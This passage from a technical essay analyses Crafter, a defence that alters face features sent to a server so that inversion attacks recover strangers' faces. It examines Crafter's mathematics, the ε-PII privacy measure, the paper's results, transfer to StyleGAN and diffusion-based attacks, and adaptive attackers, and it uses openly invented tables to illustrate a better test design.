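whose derivative with respect to F is (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. The implicit formula has H = AᵀA and M = −Aᵀ, so −H⁻¹M is also (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

For example, suppose the latent code is a single number z and A is the column (1, 2), so a face with code z has features (z, 2z). If the user's features are (3, 1), then AᵀA = 5 and the attacker's answer is z* = (3 + 2)/5 = 1. The derivative of z* with respect to the features is (0.2, 0.4), so raising the first feature by 0.5 should raise z* by 0.1. It does, since (3.5 + 2)/5 = 1.1.

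The same example shows what Crafter leaves unchanged. The features (3, 1) are the sum of (1, 2), which the generator can produce, and a remainder of (2, −1), which it can't. Suppose the device is set up to make the attacker recover a stranger with code 3. The smallest change that does this is to send (3, 6) + (2, −1) = (5, 5). The part that the generator can produce now belongs to the stranger, but the remainder is still the user's. Crafter leaves the remainder unchanged because no change in that direction affects the simulated attack.

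Keeping the remainder helps the features stay useful, because it may contain details that the server needs, but an attacker with another generator might be able to read some of it. Real encoders aren't linear and Adam uses separate step sizes, so the actual changes won't follow the example exactly. The defence still depends on its substitute, because the gradient only gives the device information about faces that the substitute can produce.

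In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019), the source of Crafter's method, the theorem also requires an invertible Hessian and a search that has reached a point of zero slope. The paper assumes for simplicity that the search has only one solution. An attack on a deep encoder may have many, so a real attacker who starts from other random codes may reach a different face from the one the device planned for.

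### Cutting the series short

The remaining problem is H⁻¹. Crafter approximates it with a Neumann series:

H⁻¹ = α · [ I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … ]

This is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). It converges if α is small enough for the powers to shrink. The device doesn't have to construct H, because automatic differentiation can compute the product of H and a vector directly. Crafter uses α = 0.001 and stops after about 150 terms.

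That is a long way from the full inverse in many directions. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the true inverse is 1/h. The first n terms add up to

[1 − (1 − αh)ⁿ] / h

so they recover a share 1 − (1 − αh)ⁿ of it. With Crafter's settings the shares are:

| Curvature h | True inverse | Sum of 150 terms | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.150 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.149 | 1.5% |
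| 1 | 1 | 0.139 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.078 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | nearly 100% |

The sum never exceeds nα = 0.15, however flat the direction. In a flat direction, the face can change a lot while its features hardly change, so these directions mislead the attacker with the least change to the features. The truncated series makes them look much less promising than they are.

If every direction had curvature 1, this error wouldn't matter much. The privacy gradient would keep its direction and shrink to 14% of its proper length, which has nearly the same effect as multiplying β by seven. Wang and colleagues choose β by looking at the results, so their choice would compensate for the error. The shrinkage also means that β = 1 doesn't effectively give privacy and utility equal weight. With uneven curvature, the gradient's direction changes as well, and no choice of β can correct that. The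 paper doesn't report the curvatures, so it's hard to know how large the error is in practice.

The curvature also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Wang and colleagues use plain distance, not squared distance. In the linear example, this change leaves the solution and its exact derivative the same but divides the Hessian by the remaining distance ‖F − Az*‖. A poor fit therefore makes the loss flatter, so 150 terms recover less of the inverse.

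The truncation can be seen more charitably as modelling an attacker who takes a limited number of steps. Lorraine and colleagues proved that stopping after n terms gives the same result as differentiating through n gradient steps of size α that start at the solution. Crafter's gradient therefore corresponds to an attacker who responds to each change in F with about 150 very small steps. A real attacker also stops at some point and may never finish moving along the flat directions. But the attackers in the paper take more steps than this, 600 in the tests on existing services and 1,000 in the tests on training new models.

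The evidence that a short series can be good enough comes mostly from other problems. On a small linear network where Lorraine and colleagues could compute the exact answer, the Neumann series usually gave a more accurate direction but a less accurate length than conjugate gradient, a common alternative. In another test, they tuned a network that alters training images. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% when they replaced the inverse with the identity matrix, and 94.6% with three terms of the series. They also found the series more stable than conjugate gradient. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023), however, warns that both methods can be numerically unstable and that α needs careful setting.

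Crafter might not need the approximation. Lorraine and colleagues designed it for networks with millions of weights, whose Hessians are too large to store. A latent code of 500 numbers has a Hessian of only 250,000 entries per image, and the device could compute all of it with 500 Hessian-vector products, compared with 150 for the approximation. The exact calculation would be much slower for the larger images in the paper, which have latent codes of 3,000 numbers.

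### A privacy measure that depends on the generator

Wang and colleagues also turn the privacy loss into a formal definition. Let M be the system that alters the features, and let G∘M(·) be the distribution of faces that an attacker using G reconstructs from its output. M satisfies ε-perceptual inversion indistinguishability (ε-PII) on the private images if

EMD( G∘M(private images), G∘M(public images) ) ≤ ε

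Crafter uses the average faces as the second distribution. A small ε means that the attacker's reconstructions, as a group, look much like faces the generator would produce without any private features.

The paper compares this with differential privacy, which requires a randomised system to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs whether or not any one person's data are included. In the standard version, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1.

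Both definitions use ε to limit what an attacker gains from private data, but the two values aren't comparable. In differential privacy, ε limits a ratio of probabilities for every possible dataset, while in ε-PII it is a distance between images and applies only to the private images the defender measured. Differential privacy also uses a worst-case measure, whereas EMD is an average over faces, so ε could be small even if one user's reconstruction is very accurate. An ε-PII value also applies only to a single attack with a single generator. Wang and colleagues also relate their definition to t-closeness, an older rule for data tables that limits the EMD between a sensitive attribute's distribution in one group and its distribution in the whole table.

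A deeper problem with comparing groups of faces is that a model can meet the definition of perfect privacy even when an attacker has reconstructed every private user's face perfectly. Suppose the private users are a random sample of the same population as the public images. The perfect reconstructions then have the same distribution as faces in that population, so the EMD is zero if the generator reproduces the population.

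Crafter can still protect people because it works with small samples. A set of 64 users and a set of 64 random faces contain different individuals, so the two sets differ even if both come from the same population. Reducing this difference pulls the users' reconstructions towards particular strangers. The protection comes from matching those strangers, which the definition for whole populations doesn't require.

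Wang and colleagues also mention that EMD can be imprecise when the two sets of images differ too much in stability, so they adjust the public faces to have the same pixel mean and variance as the private images.

The paper's theorem about ε needs careful reading too. It limits how far Crafter's ε can be from the best value achievable with the same change to the features, and so doesn't show that ε is small. The limit includes the term

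2(Q_avg + Q) · √( log(1/δ) / 2b )

where b is the batch size, the result holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and Q_avg and Q are upper limits on the size of the critic's scores. The 2 at the front appears to be a mistake, because adding up the steps of the authors' own proof gives 4. With 64 images and δ = 0.05, the corrected term is about 0.61(Q_avg + Q). The distance itself can never exceed Q_avg + Q, so this one term already allows a gap of 61% of the maximum. The theorem also assumes that the device finds the best possible F for its sample, which gradient descent on a deep network can't promise.

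### Does the choice of generator matter to ε?

Wang and colleagues argue that choosing another G would change the value of ε, but they expect a lower ε to still mean better protection against real attacks, as long as G is well trained and can invert features reliably. If they are right, a defender could tell which of two settings is safer without the attacker's generator.

Their evidence is that ε rose together with attack accuracy, feature similarity and SSIM on two sets of faces, in both kinds of service and against several attacks. This is good support for using ε to compare settings of Crafter once a defender has chosen a generator. However, the paper describes no test in which two generators score the same sets of features, which is the comparison the claim is about.

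Some pairs of generators will rank defences differently. Suppose the features are two numbers, one for the eyes and one for the mouth, and that generator 1 can vary only the eyes and generator 2 only the mouth. A defence that scrambles the eyes could then get a low ε with generator 1 and a high ε with generator 2, while a defence that scrambles the mouth would get the reverse. Good face generators overlap far more than these two, so they may well give the same ranking most of the time. How much overlap is enough has to be tested empirically, because knowing that the generators are well trained doesn't settle it.

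Crafter also uses the same generator to minimise ε and to measure it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from exploiting weaknesses specific to that generator. Measuring ε with a second generator, not used in the defence, would be a fairer test.

### Results with the same generator

For the main test on existing services, Wang and colleagues used CelebA, with different people in the public and private sets. The server had to recognise 40 facial attributes, such as a big nose. They measured the server's performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the attribute than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

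Crafter at β = 1 reduced the white-box attack's accuracy from 49.22% without a defence to 8.59%, and the server's AUC fell by 0.05. In this test, the attacker searched with the defender's own generator, with the same architecture and 500 latent dimensions.

| Setting | Attack accuracy with the WGAN | Accuracy of a classifier trained on original features |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.22% | not reported |
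| β = 0.5 | 5.98% | 9.38% |
| β = 1 | 8.59% | 17.97% |
| β = 2 | 13.02% | 21.09% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/384, apart from rounding, which suggests that the test used 384 images. If so, the evaluation model recognised 189 people before the defence and 33 after it at β = 1. The margin of error on the second result would be about ±3 percentage points. That is small compared with the drop from 49%, but it makes the difference between β = 0.5 and β = 1 uncertain.

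The last column comes from a test in which the attacker had obtained unprotected features of the same people, labelled with their names. The attacker trained a classifier on them and applied it to the protected features without reconstructing any images. At β = 1 this identified about twice as many people as the WGAN attack, so the protected features still contain information about identity that the WGAN attack misses. Wang and colleagues conclude that users must keep the names attached to their original features secret, and think this is realistic because users have no reason to share them.

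The results were similar when the server used the features to train a new model. Attack accuracy fell from 43% to 10% at β = 1, and AUC fell by 0.02. A company could avoid the privacy risk altogether by training only on public images, but these may be a poor match for the task. In a test with a deliberately unbalanced public set, training on public images alone gave an AUC of 0.76, and adding the private images could raise it to 0.82.

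A simpler version, Crafter-z, changes the latent code directly and sends the features of the resulting generated face, which avoids the implicit gradient. In the linear example, it would send (3, 6) and discard the remainder (2, −1). On CelebA, one setting of Crafter-z lowered attack accuracy to 5.73%, but the server's AUC was only 0.72. Another kept the AUC at 0.91 but left attack accuracy at 34%. The learning rate affected this trade-off much more than β did, which makes Crafter-z awkward to tune. The poor results fit the idea that the server's task depends on details the generator can't reproduce.

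Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), using 128 by 128 pixel images and ten attributes. These images were much easier to attack. Without a defence, the WGAN attack reached 81.77%, a black-box decoder reached 92.97%, and a hybrid that adjusted the pixels of the decoder's output reached 97.65%. The WGAN attack, which Crafter simulates, was the weakest of the three even though it had white-box access.

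Crafter needed larger values of β here, from 3.5 to 7. It gave the best balance of privacy and utility against the WGAN attack among the defences compared. Two defences that train against a simulated decoder did better against the decoder and hybrid attacks, but lost this advantage once the attacker retrained. Microsoft's commercial face-recognition service, used as a second evaluator of the reconstructions from the WGAN attack, gave similar results.

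Utility was worse on a third collection, VGGFace2. The task was to classify hair colour, and the attacker again used a WGAN. The reconstructions had a mean SSIM of 0.27 at β = 2, 0.29 at β = 5 and 0.32 at β = 7, with utility scores of 0.50, 0.59 and 0.69. If these scores are AUCs, as in the rest of the paper, classification from the features at β = 2 was no better than guessing, which makes them useless to the service. The small loss of utility on CelebA may therefore not be typical.

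### Can people recognise the reconstructions?

A test with 35 people mostly checked whether the evaluation model was missing an obvious likeness in the protected LFW reconstructions. Each participant answered ten questions, all about different people. For each question, they saw a reconstruction made at β = 4.5 and chose among four faces and "none above". In two questions, none of the faces was correct.

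The macro-F1 score was 0.251, compared with 0.200 for random guessing. For each of the five options, this score combines how often participants chose it when it was correct with how often it was correct when they chose it, then averages the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence works for human observers.

The detailed answers support this somewhat better than the overall score does. Participants gave 91 correct answers out of 350 (26%), but 27 of these were "none above", a popular answer in general. In the eight questions that included the right person, participants found that person 64 times out of 280 (23%), close to the 20% expected from guessing.

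Participants were right about 35% of the time when the correct face was option C or D, and about 11% of the time when it was A or B. Each letter was the correct answer to only two questions, so one or two recognisable reconstructions could explain the difference. The participants were all university students under 30. The study had no comparison group that saw undefended reconstructions, so it's unclear how well they would have done without Crafter.

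### The cost of running it

Crafter took between 27 and 54 seconds per LFW image on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, depending on the size of the features. LowKey, a defence that alters photographs to confuse face-recognition systems, took 87 seconds per image in the same comparison.

The Neumann series takes up 71.5% of the running time, as the device computes about 75,000 products with the Hessian over 500 rounds of 150 terms each. The simulated attack is the other slow step. Wang and colleagues have already made it faster by training a small network to guess the latent code from the features and starting the search from this guess. On LFW, 100 search steps with the guess worked as well as 600 without it.

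Even the fastest result is slow for an app that has to respond to a selfie. According to the conference slides, features are sent to a server partly because the user's device has limited computing power. Crafter requires the same device to run a generator, an encoder and a critic through hundreds of rounds of optimisation before it sends anything. That could be acceptable for volunteers who contribute photographs to a training set overnight, but live predictions on a phone would probably need a much faster version.

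## What happens when the attacker uses a different generator

Crafter changes only the part of a user's features that its own generator can reproduce. An attacker with a different generator may be able to reconstruct some of the rest. Published tests suggest that this matters little if the attacker's generator closely resembles the defender's. There is much less evidence about attackers who use a StyleGAN or a diffusion model.

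### Why protection may not transfer

Suppose an image consists of three numbers and the encoder outputs them unchanged as the features. The user's image is x = (1, 2, 2), and the average face is (0, 0, 0). The defender's substitute generator can vary the first two numbers but always sets the third to zero.

Without a defence, an attacker who uses the same generator finds the closest image that generator can produce, which is (1, 2, 0). The squared error is 4 and comes entirely from the missing third number. The defender wants this attacker to see the average face, and the smallest change that achieves this is to send F = (0, 0, 2). The attacker then reconstructs (0, 0, 0), and the squared error rises to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

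Other attackers do better against the same F:

| What the attacker's generator can vary | Reconstruction without defence | Squared error | Reconstruction with defence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers 1 and 2 (the defender's substitute) | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 9 |
| Numbers 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 2) | 4 | (0, 0, 2) | 5 |
| Number 3 only | (0, 0, 2) | 5 | (0, 0, 2) | 5 |

The second attacker can no longer recover the first number, which both generators can vary, but still recovers the third number exactly. The defence has no effect on the third attacker.

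Real generators will usually overlap in a less tidy way. Suppose that each generator can vary the image along only one direction, with an angle θ between the defender's direction u and the attacker's direction v. Both have length 1, and the user's face is x = v, which the attacker could reconstruct perfectly without a defence. The defender removes the part of x that lies along u:

F = v − (cos θ) u

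The attacker then measures how much of F lies along v:

v · F = 1 − cos² θ = sin² θ

When the defender's generator differs from the attacker's by an angle of 10 degrees, the attacker recovers 3% of the face. The attacker recovers 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees. A slightly wrong generator therefore still protects well, but the protection weakens quickly as the mismatch grows.

### Other WGANs

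Wang and colleagues tested Crafter against several generators that the defender hadn't simulated. The defender's substitute was G1, the paper's main WGAN, with a latent code of 500 numbers. The attackers used versions of G1 with other latent dimensions, and a second WGAN, G2. On CelebA at β = 1, attack accuracy varied by no more than 3 percentage points and feature similarity by no more than 0.01. Wang and colleagues mention five latent dimensions in the text but plot only four: 200, 300, 400 and 500.

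This is encouraging because a generator with a different latent dimension must be trained separately and ends up with different weights, so the defence doesn't seem to rely on the substitute's exact weights. But all these generators are similar. G1 turns the latent code into an 8-by-8 grid with 256 channels and enlarges it with three transposed convolutions (layers that expand a grid). G2 starts from a 4-by-4 grid with 512 channels and uses four of these layers. Both were trained on the same public faces. The angle between them, as described in the example above, may therefore be small.

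The matched attack identified 8.59% of people, so 3 points more would be an increase of about a third. Three points is also about the test's margin of error, so the test couldn't reliably detect a moderate loss of protection. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of G2 or the other versions of G1 on undefended features. If G2 is a weaker attack than G1 on those features, equal accuracy under Crafter would mean that Crafter protects less well against G2.

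The attacker could also train the same kind of generator on other images. Wang and colleagues found that the attack was usually strongest when the attacker's WGAN used the same public dataset as the defender's, so they left out the results for other public datasets. The reported results are a reasonable worst case if the other datasets match the private faces less closely, but they don't cover an attacker who finds a closer match.

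One test comes close to this by having the attacker retrain the generator with a leaked 10% of each person's private images. Attack accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points at β = 0.5, by 2.3 at β = 1 and by 0.3 at β = 2. These increases are small, but the attacker also had few leaked images. The private sets contain about 21,000 images and the public set 200,000, so the leaked images would make up only about 1% of the total if the attacker trained on them together with the public set.

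### StyleGAN

A StyleGAN differs much more from the defender's WGAN. Wang and colleagues used one in an attack based on the method of An and colleagues. On CelebA, it identified nobody in the protected features. On VGGFace2, they compared the two generators by SSIM:

| β | WGAN, mean | WGAN, worst | StyleGAN, mean | StyleGAN, worst | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
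| 5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The "worst" columns give the highest SSIM of any single reconstruction. StyleGAN did worse than the WGAN in every comparison, and Wang and colleagues conclude that Crafter is effective against StyleGAN.

Neither the paper nor its appendices give the StyleGAN attack's success rate on undefended features, so it may have identified nobody because it never worked. The matched WGAN attack still identified between 6% and 13% of people, depending on β. If the StyleGAN attack worked properly, Crafter protected people better against a generator it had never simulated than against the one it was designed to counter. This is possible, but a weak attack seems more likely.

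This attack might have been weak because An and colleagues designed it for class inversion, but here it had to match features from the first few layers of a network. Low resolution may also have hurt it, since the CelebA images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and PPA did poorly at that size too.

The StyleGAN test also changes the public data. For the WGAN attacks, the public and private faces came from the same collection, but the StyleGAN was trained on CelebA and used to attack faces from VGGFace2. Its low SSIM could therefore reflect the change of dataset instead of architecture. If faces are cropped or aligned differently in the two collections, SSIM would fall even for a recognisable reconstruction. The paper describes no other training data for the StyleGAN, so it's also unclear how the test on CelebA was set up.

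The table contains some evidence that Crafter interferes with the StyleGAN attack. As β rises from 2 to 7, Crafter changes the features less, and StyleGAN's mean SSIM rises from 0.20 to 0.27. But the mean SSIM without the defence could be 0.3 or 0.8, which would lead to very different conclusions about the defence.

StyleGAN attacks on features can work. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) describe GLASS, a 2023 attack that searches StyleGAN2's outputs for an image whose features match the intercepted ones. They say it produces high-fidelity images and gets past several earlier defences. Running GLASS on both the original and the protected features would be a much more informative test of Crafter.

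### Is a fair substitute enough?

Wang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that Crafter transfers well as long as the simulated attack can reliably extract identity. On this view, a defender needs only a generator with "fair reconstruction performance" on the encoder. The three-number example is a counterexample in principle. Without a defence, the first two generators reconstruct the image equally well, with a squared error of 4, but a defence built using one of them protects much less against the other.

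There is a better version of the argument, however. Let P_s x be the image that the substitute reconstructs from undefended features, and let P_a do the same job for the attacker's generator. The defender sends F = x − P_s x, and the attacker reconstructs P_a F. In the linear example, a reconstruction is never longer than the features it comes from, so

‖P_a F‖ ≤ ‖F‖ = ‖x − P_s x‖

The right-hand side is the substitute's reconstruction error without a defence, so no other generator can recover more than the substitute misses. In the example, the limit is 2, and the second attacker reaches it by recovering (0, 0, 2). If the substitute missed almost nothing, no other generator could recover much.

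The quality of the substitute generator matters, but "fair" is probably too low a standard. When Crafter's WGAN reconstructed faces from undefended features, the evaluation model identified only about half of the people in CelebA, because the other reconstructions didn't look enough like the person. Real encoders also complicate the argument, because a deep encoder can turn a visible difference between two faces into a small difference in features. Even a small remaining difference in features might therefore matter.

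A better substitute can also leave the server with less information about the user. If the defender's generator could vary all three numbers, the defender would have to send (0, 0, 0) to make the attacker see the average face. This would stop every attacker, but it would also give the server no information about the user. Crafter uses β to avoid such large changes, so it also gives up some of the protection that a better substitute could offer.

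Wang and colleagues change the attacker's generator but always use G1 as the defender's substitute. Testing their explanation directly would require building Crafter around several generators of different quality, attacking each version with the same set of generators, and checking whether better reconstruction leads to better transfer.

### Attacks without a generator

The black-box decoder and the hybrid attack are also mismatches, because neither searches a generator's outputs. The hybrid attack adjusts the pixels of the decoder's output.

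Wang and colleagues reason that a defence against white-box attackers should also work against black-box attackers, because white-box attacks are typically stronger. That premise holds on CelebA, where the WGAN attack reached 49% on undefended features and the decoder reached about 34%. But on LFW the WGAN attack was the weakest of the three, so a defence built around it may not have simulated the strongest attack.

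In the three-number example, an attacker who adjusts the pixels directly would recover F. This attacker reconstructs the image exactly without the defence, but gets (0, 0, 2) with it, a squared error of 5. The defence helps somewhat, but the attacker still recovers everything the defender left unchanged. Real encoders lose information, so a real pixel attack can't recover F as exactly.

Crafter reduced the decoder attack's accuracy and SSIM to about the same level as the WGAN attack's, or lower. On CelebA, this was partly because the decoder attack's scores were lower to begin with. On LFW, Crafter also reduced the success of the hybrid attack.

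The appendices also give figures for Crafter-z, the simpler version that sends the features of a generated face. Here it's possible to compare each attack with its own undefended accuracy. These are the results on CelebA at β = 20, with the percentage reduction in parentheses:

| Learning rate | WGAN attack | Decoder attack | Server's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.22% | about 34% | not applicable |
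| 0.0001 | 34.11% (−31%) | 10.16% (−70%) | 0.91 |
| 0.0005 | 9.89% (−80%) | 7.03% (−79%) | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 5.73% (−88%) | 2.34% (−93%) | 0.72 |

At the lowest learning rate, Crafter-z protected people much better against the decoder than against the WGAN it was built around. This may be because Crafter-z sends no remainder. Its features describe a face that the substitute can produce, so the decoder can't recover details that the substitute lacks. In the three-number example, Crafter-z would send (0, 0, 0), and every generator in the table would have a squared error of 9, but the server would also lose the third number.

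Transfer can also fail in the other direction. Adversarial learning, one of the defences that Wang and colleagues compared with Crafter, trains the encoder against a simulated decoder. When they attacked it on CelebA with the WGAN, the defence reduced attack accuracy by only about 40% relative to the undefended level, to around 30%, and it lowered the server's AUC by 0.20.

### Newer attacks with StyleGAN and diffusion models

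Research on feature inversion has moved towards generators very different from Crafter's WGAN. Lei and colleagues' attack, DRAG, uses Stable Diffusion. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, runs that estimate through the encoder, and steers the next step to bring the features closer to the intercepted ones. It uses an estimate because the encoder was trained on clean images, so its features for a noisy image would be unreliable. A second version refines a decoder's rough reconstruction, and so combines two kinds of attack that the defender may not have simulated.

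Lei and colleagues used DRAG to attack two families of public image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, with 30 images from three collections. They also tested the attack against two defences, DISCO and NoPeek. DISCO is a partial test of transfer because it learns which parts of the features to hide by training against a simulated decoder. DRAG could still reconstruct images from the deeper layers, at least at the weaker settings of both defences. The sample is small, and a stronger setting might have stopped the attack but made the features less useful to the server.

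DRAG used the same generator for faces, objects and everyday scenes. GLASS, a comparison attack, had a StyleGAN suited to each type of image, and Lei and colleagues note that this gave it an advantage. DRAG still outperformed earlier attacks on features from deep layers. An attacker may therefore not need to train a generator or find one that specialises in faces.

An attacker who wants to train a diffusion model specifically for inversion faces a different problem. The network predicts the noise in an image rather than the clean image, so it's hard to add a training term that depends on what the image shows. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) uses two networks, one to predict the noise and one to predict the clean image, so the attacker can apply such terms to the second.

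Crafter can't easily use a diffusion attack as its substitute, even if the defender correctly guesses that the attacker will use one. Crafter's gradient calculation is based on the attack ending at a latent code where the slope of one fixed loss is zero. DRAG adds fresh random noise as it runs and stops after a set number of steps, so it doesn't have to end at such a point. The defender could treat the whole noise-removal process as one large generator, but this would make Crafter much slower still.

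StyleGAN attacks have also improved. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply IF-GMI's search inside the generator to feature inversion. Their attack, PFO, first improves many random latent codes to find a good starting point, then works through a StyleGAN2 block by block as IF-GMI does. They report that PFO outperformed earlier attacks, including when the public images poorly matched the private ones, and that it held up better against defences.

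In the three-number example, this is like an attacker who starts with the defender's own generator and then finds a way to vary the third number too. This attacker would recover (0, 0, 2) from the protected features, even though the defender had guessed the generator correctly.

*How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) tests each defence against an attack that optimises the image directly and another that uses a generator, and it includes an unprotected model as a baseline. Reconstructions from the unprotected model had an SSIM above 0.98, which shows that an attack worked before the defence was added. Crafter's StyleGAN test doesn't provide this information. Lei and colleagues didn't test Crafter, so its performance against a diffusion attack appears to be an open question.

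### A better test

A fair test would build the same defence around several substitutes and attack each version with several generators. The researcher would first tune every attack on undefended features and record its success. An attack that fails there can't tell us much about a defence. The relative reduction is then

1 − (attack accuracy with the defence) / (attack accuracy without it)

The researcher would also need to adjust β so that the server's performance falls by the same amount for every substitute. Otherwise, one substitute could seem to transfer better only because it changes the features more. The attacks should use the same public images and, where possible, the same loss and computing budget. A separate test could change the public images while keeping the architecture fixed. At least one attack should be of a kind that no substitute simulates.

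The following results are **invented** to illustrate the method, under the assumption that the defender has a computationally practical way to simulate a diffusion attack. Each cell gives attack accuracy, with the relative reduction in parentheses.

| Defender's substitute | WGAN attack | StyleGAN attack | Diffusion attack | Pixel attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
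| WGAN | 10% (−80%) | 30% (−50%) | 48% (−40%) | 42% (−40%) | 48% |
| StyleGAN | 20% (−60%) | 12% (−80%) | 40% (−50%) | 35% (−50%) | 40% |
| Diffusion model | 25% (−50%) | 24% (−60%) | 16% (−80%) | 35% (−50%) | 35% |

When the attacker chooses the most successful attack, the diffusion model is the best substitute and the WGAN is the worst. The attacker identifies 35% of people when the defence is built around the diffusion model, compared with 48% when it is built around the WGAN. Reporting only matched attacks would reverse this ranking, because the WGAN lowers the accuracy of those attacks to 10%, while the diffusion model lowers it to 16%.

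Wang and colleagues agree that a defence's final score should reflect the worst case, which they define as the highest accuracy that any basic or adaptive attack achieves, whatever access the attacker has. By that standard, a StyleGAN attack that identifies nobody doesn't change Crafter's score, because the WGAN attack already achieves higher accuracy.

The relative reduction, by contrast, shows whether protection transfers. Suppose a badly tuned StyleGAN attack had 4% accuracy without a defence and 3% with one. The defence would have reduced the attack's accuracy by only a quarter, even though 3% looks excellent beside the other numbers in the table. With rates this low, the difference could easily be due to chance.

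Sample size matters for the stronger attacks too. To distinguish 24% from 21% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 1,500 images for each version of the defence, if the two sets were independent. Testing both versions on the same images would probably reduce this number. At Crafter's speed on LFW, protecting 1,500 images would take between 11 and 22 hours on one graphics card. Running the attacks would take more time, but testing a few substitutes should still be feasible.

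### One substitute or several?

A defender who doesn't know which generator to expect could simulate more than one. Let L_k(F) be the privacy loss when the attacker uses generator k, so that a lower value means better protection. With K candidate generators, the defender has three main options, each with the usual utility term βL_u(F) added:

- **A single substitute:** minimise L_1(F).
- **An average:** minimise (1/K) · [L_1(F) + … + L_K(F)].
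- **A minimax choice:** minimise the largest of L_1(F), …, L_K(F).

In the three-number example, changing (1, 2, 2) to (0, 0, 2) is a squared change of 1 + 4 = 5. The defender could instead spread the same total across all three numbers, as 1 + 2 + 2, and send roughly (0, 0.59, 0.59). The squared error would then be 7 for both the generator that varies numbers 1 and 2 and the one that varies numbers 1 and 3. With the single substitute, the errors were 9 and 5. Spreading the change gives less protection in the matched case but more in the worst case.

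Averaging and minimax lead to different defenses when some candidate generators are harder to defend against than others. Averaging can leave protection against one generator poor if protection against the others improves enough. Its result also depends on how many similar generators the defender includes. With two nearly identical WGANs and one StyleGAN, the WGANs receive two-thirds of the weight. Duplicates don't affect the minimax choice, but one very strong attack can dominate it. If the defender can do little about that attack, the minimax choice may use up the permitted change in the features for a small gain and leave the other attacks poorly defended against.

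The minimax choice also needs losses that are comparable across generators. Crafter's critics measure distance only up to a constant factor, so a generator could have the largest loss just because its critic uses a larger scale. Dividing each loss by its value on undefended features would be a simple but imperfect correction.

Continuing the invented test, suppose the defender combines the WGAN, the StyleGAN and the diffusion model:

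| Defender's substitute | WGAN attack | StyleGAN attack | Diffusion attack | Pixel attack | Worst of the first three | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 25% | 24% | 16% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Average of three | 15% | 15% | 24% | 28% | 24% | 28% |
| Minimax over three | 20% | 21% | 20% | 35% | 21% | 35% |

Against the three attacks the defender simulated, the average gives the lowest mean accuracy, 18%, and the minimax choice gives the lowest maximum, 21%. The pixel attack changes the result because neither method included it. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the minimax choice could have done better against the pixel attack as well. The minimax guarantee covers only the candidates in the set, so testing whether the extra substitutes help against unfamiliar generators requires an attack from outside the set.

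Using several substitutes also takes longer. If Crafter simulated three generators in every round, and each was as fast as its current WGAN, protecting an LFW image would take between 81 and 161 seconds. The defender could instead pick one generator at random in each round, which would approximate the average in about the original time. The minimax choice is harder to speed up because the defender has to know which generator currently has the largest loss.

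A similar problem arises with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err. Networks trained on adversarial examples made with their own gradients can remain vulnerable to examples made with another network. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds examples made with several other fixed networks. This improved robustness to attacks from networks not used in training, but later attacks that transferred better reduced the gain. Using several substitute generators may help against inversion for the same reason, though the later attacks suggest that defenders should expect attackers to look for generators that the substitutes don't cover well.

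## Attackers who adapt after the defence is fixed

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts the attack to suit it. Even a defender who correctly guesses the architecture of the attacker's model doesn't know its weights, which the attacker can change after seeing the defence. In split inference, anyone can sign up as a user, run the defence on their own photographs, and collect pairs of protected features and original images. They can then train a decoder or generator on these pairs until it can undo the protection. The defender can't change any features from other users that the attacker has already stored.

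Collecting the pairs takes computing time. At Crafter's fastest speed on LFW, protecting 10,000 images would take about three days on one graphics card. Defences that retrain the encoder once and then run it normally take much less time per query.

### A game that can stop too early

Many defences train against a simulated attacker that is itself still learning. Wang and colleagues write the game between the two sides as

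x₁* = argmin over x₁ of [ L_privacy(x₁, x₂*) + β · L_utility(x₁) ]

x₂* = argmin over x₂ of L_attacker(x₁*, x₂)

Here x₁ is what the defender controls, such as the encoder's weights, and x₂ is what the simulated attacker controls, such as a decoder's weights. L_attacker is usually the reconstruction error. In the older defences, L_privacy is the negative of L_attacker, so any increase in the attacker's loss lowers the privacy loss by the same amount.

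In practice, the two sides take turns training for a few steps each, and the defender releases the encoder when training seems to have settled. Wang and colleagues object that the opponent at that point is not guaranteed to be the strongest possible. A real attacker can keep training against the released encoder, which no longer changes.

Suppose the private data are a single number x, which is either 1 or −1. The encoder sends s·x, and the decoder multiplies what it receives by d, so the squared error is (ds − 1)². With s = 1 and d = 1, the attacker recovers x exactly. If the defender switches to s = −1 while d stays at 1, the error rises to 4, which is higher than the error of 1 the attacker would get by ignoring the features and always answering 0. But the attacker can then switch to d = −1 and recover x exactly again.

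The defender should have planned for the best decoder that could follow:

max over s of min over d of (ds − 1)²

For any s other than 0, the attacker can choose d = 1/s and make no error. The only safe choice is s = 0, which sends no information.

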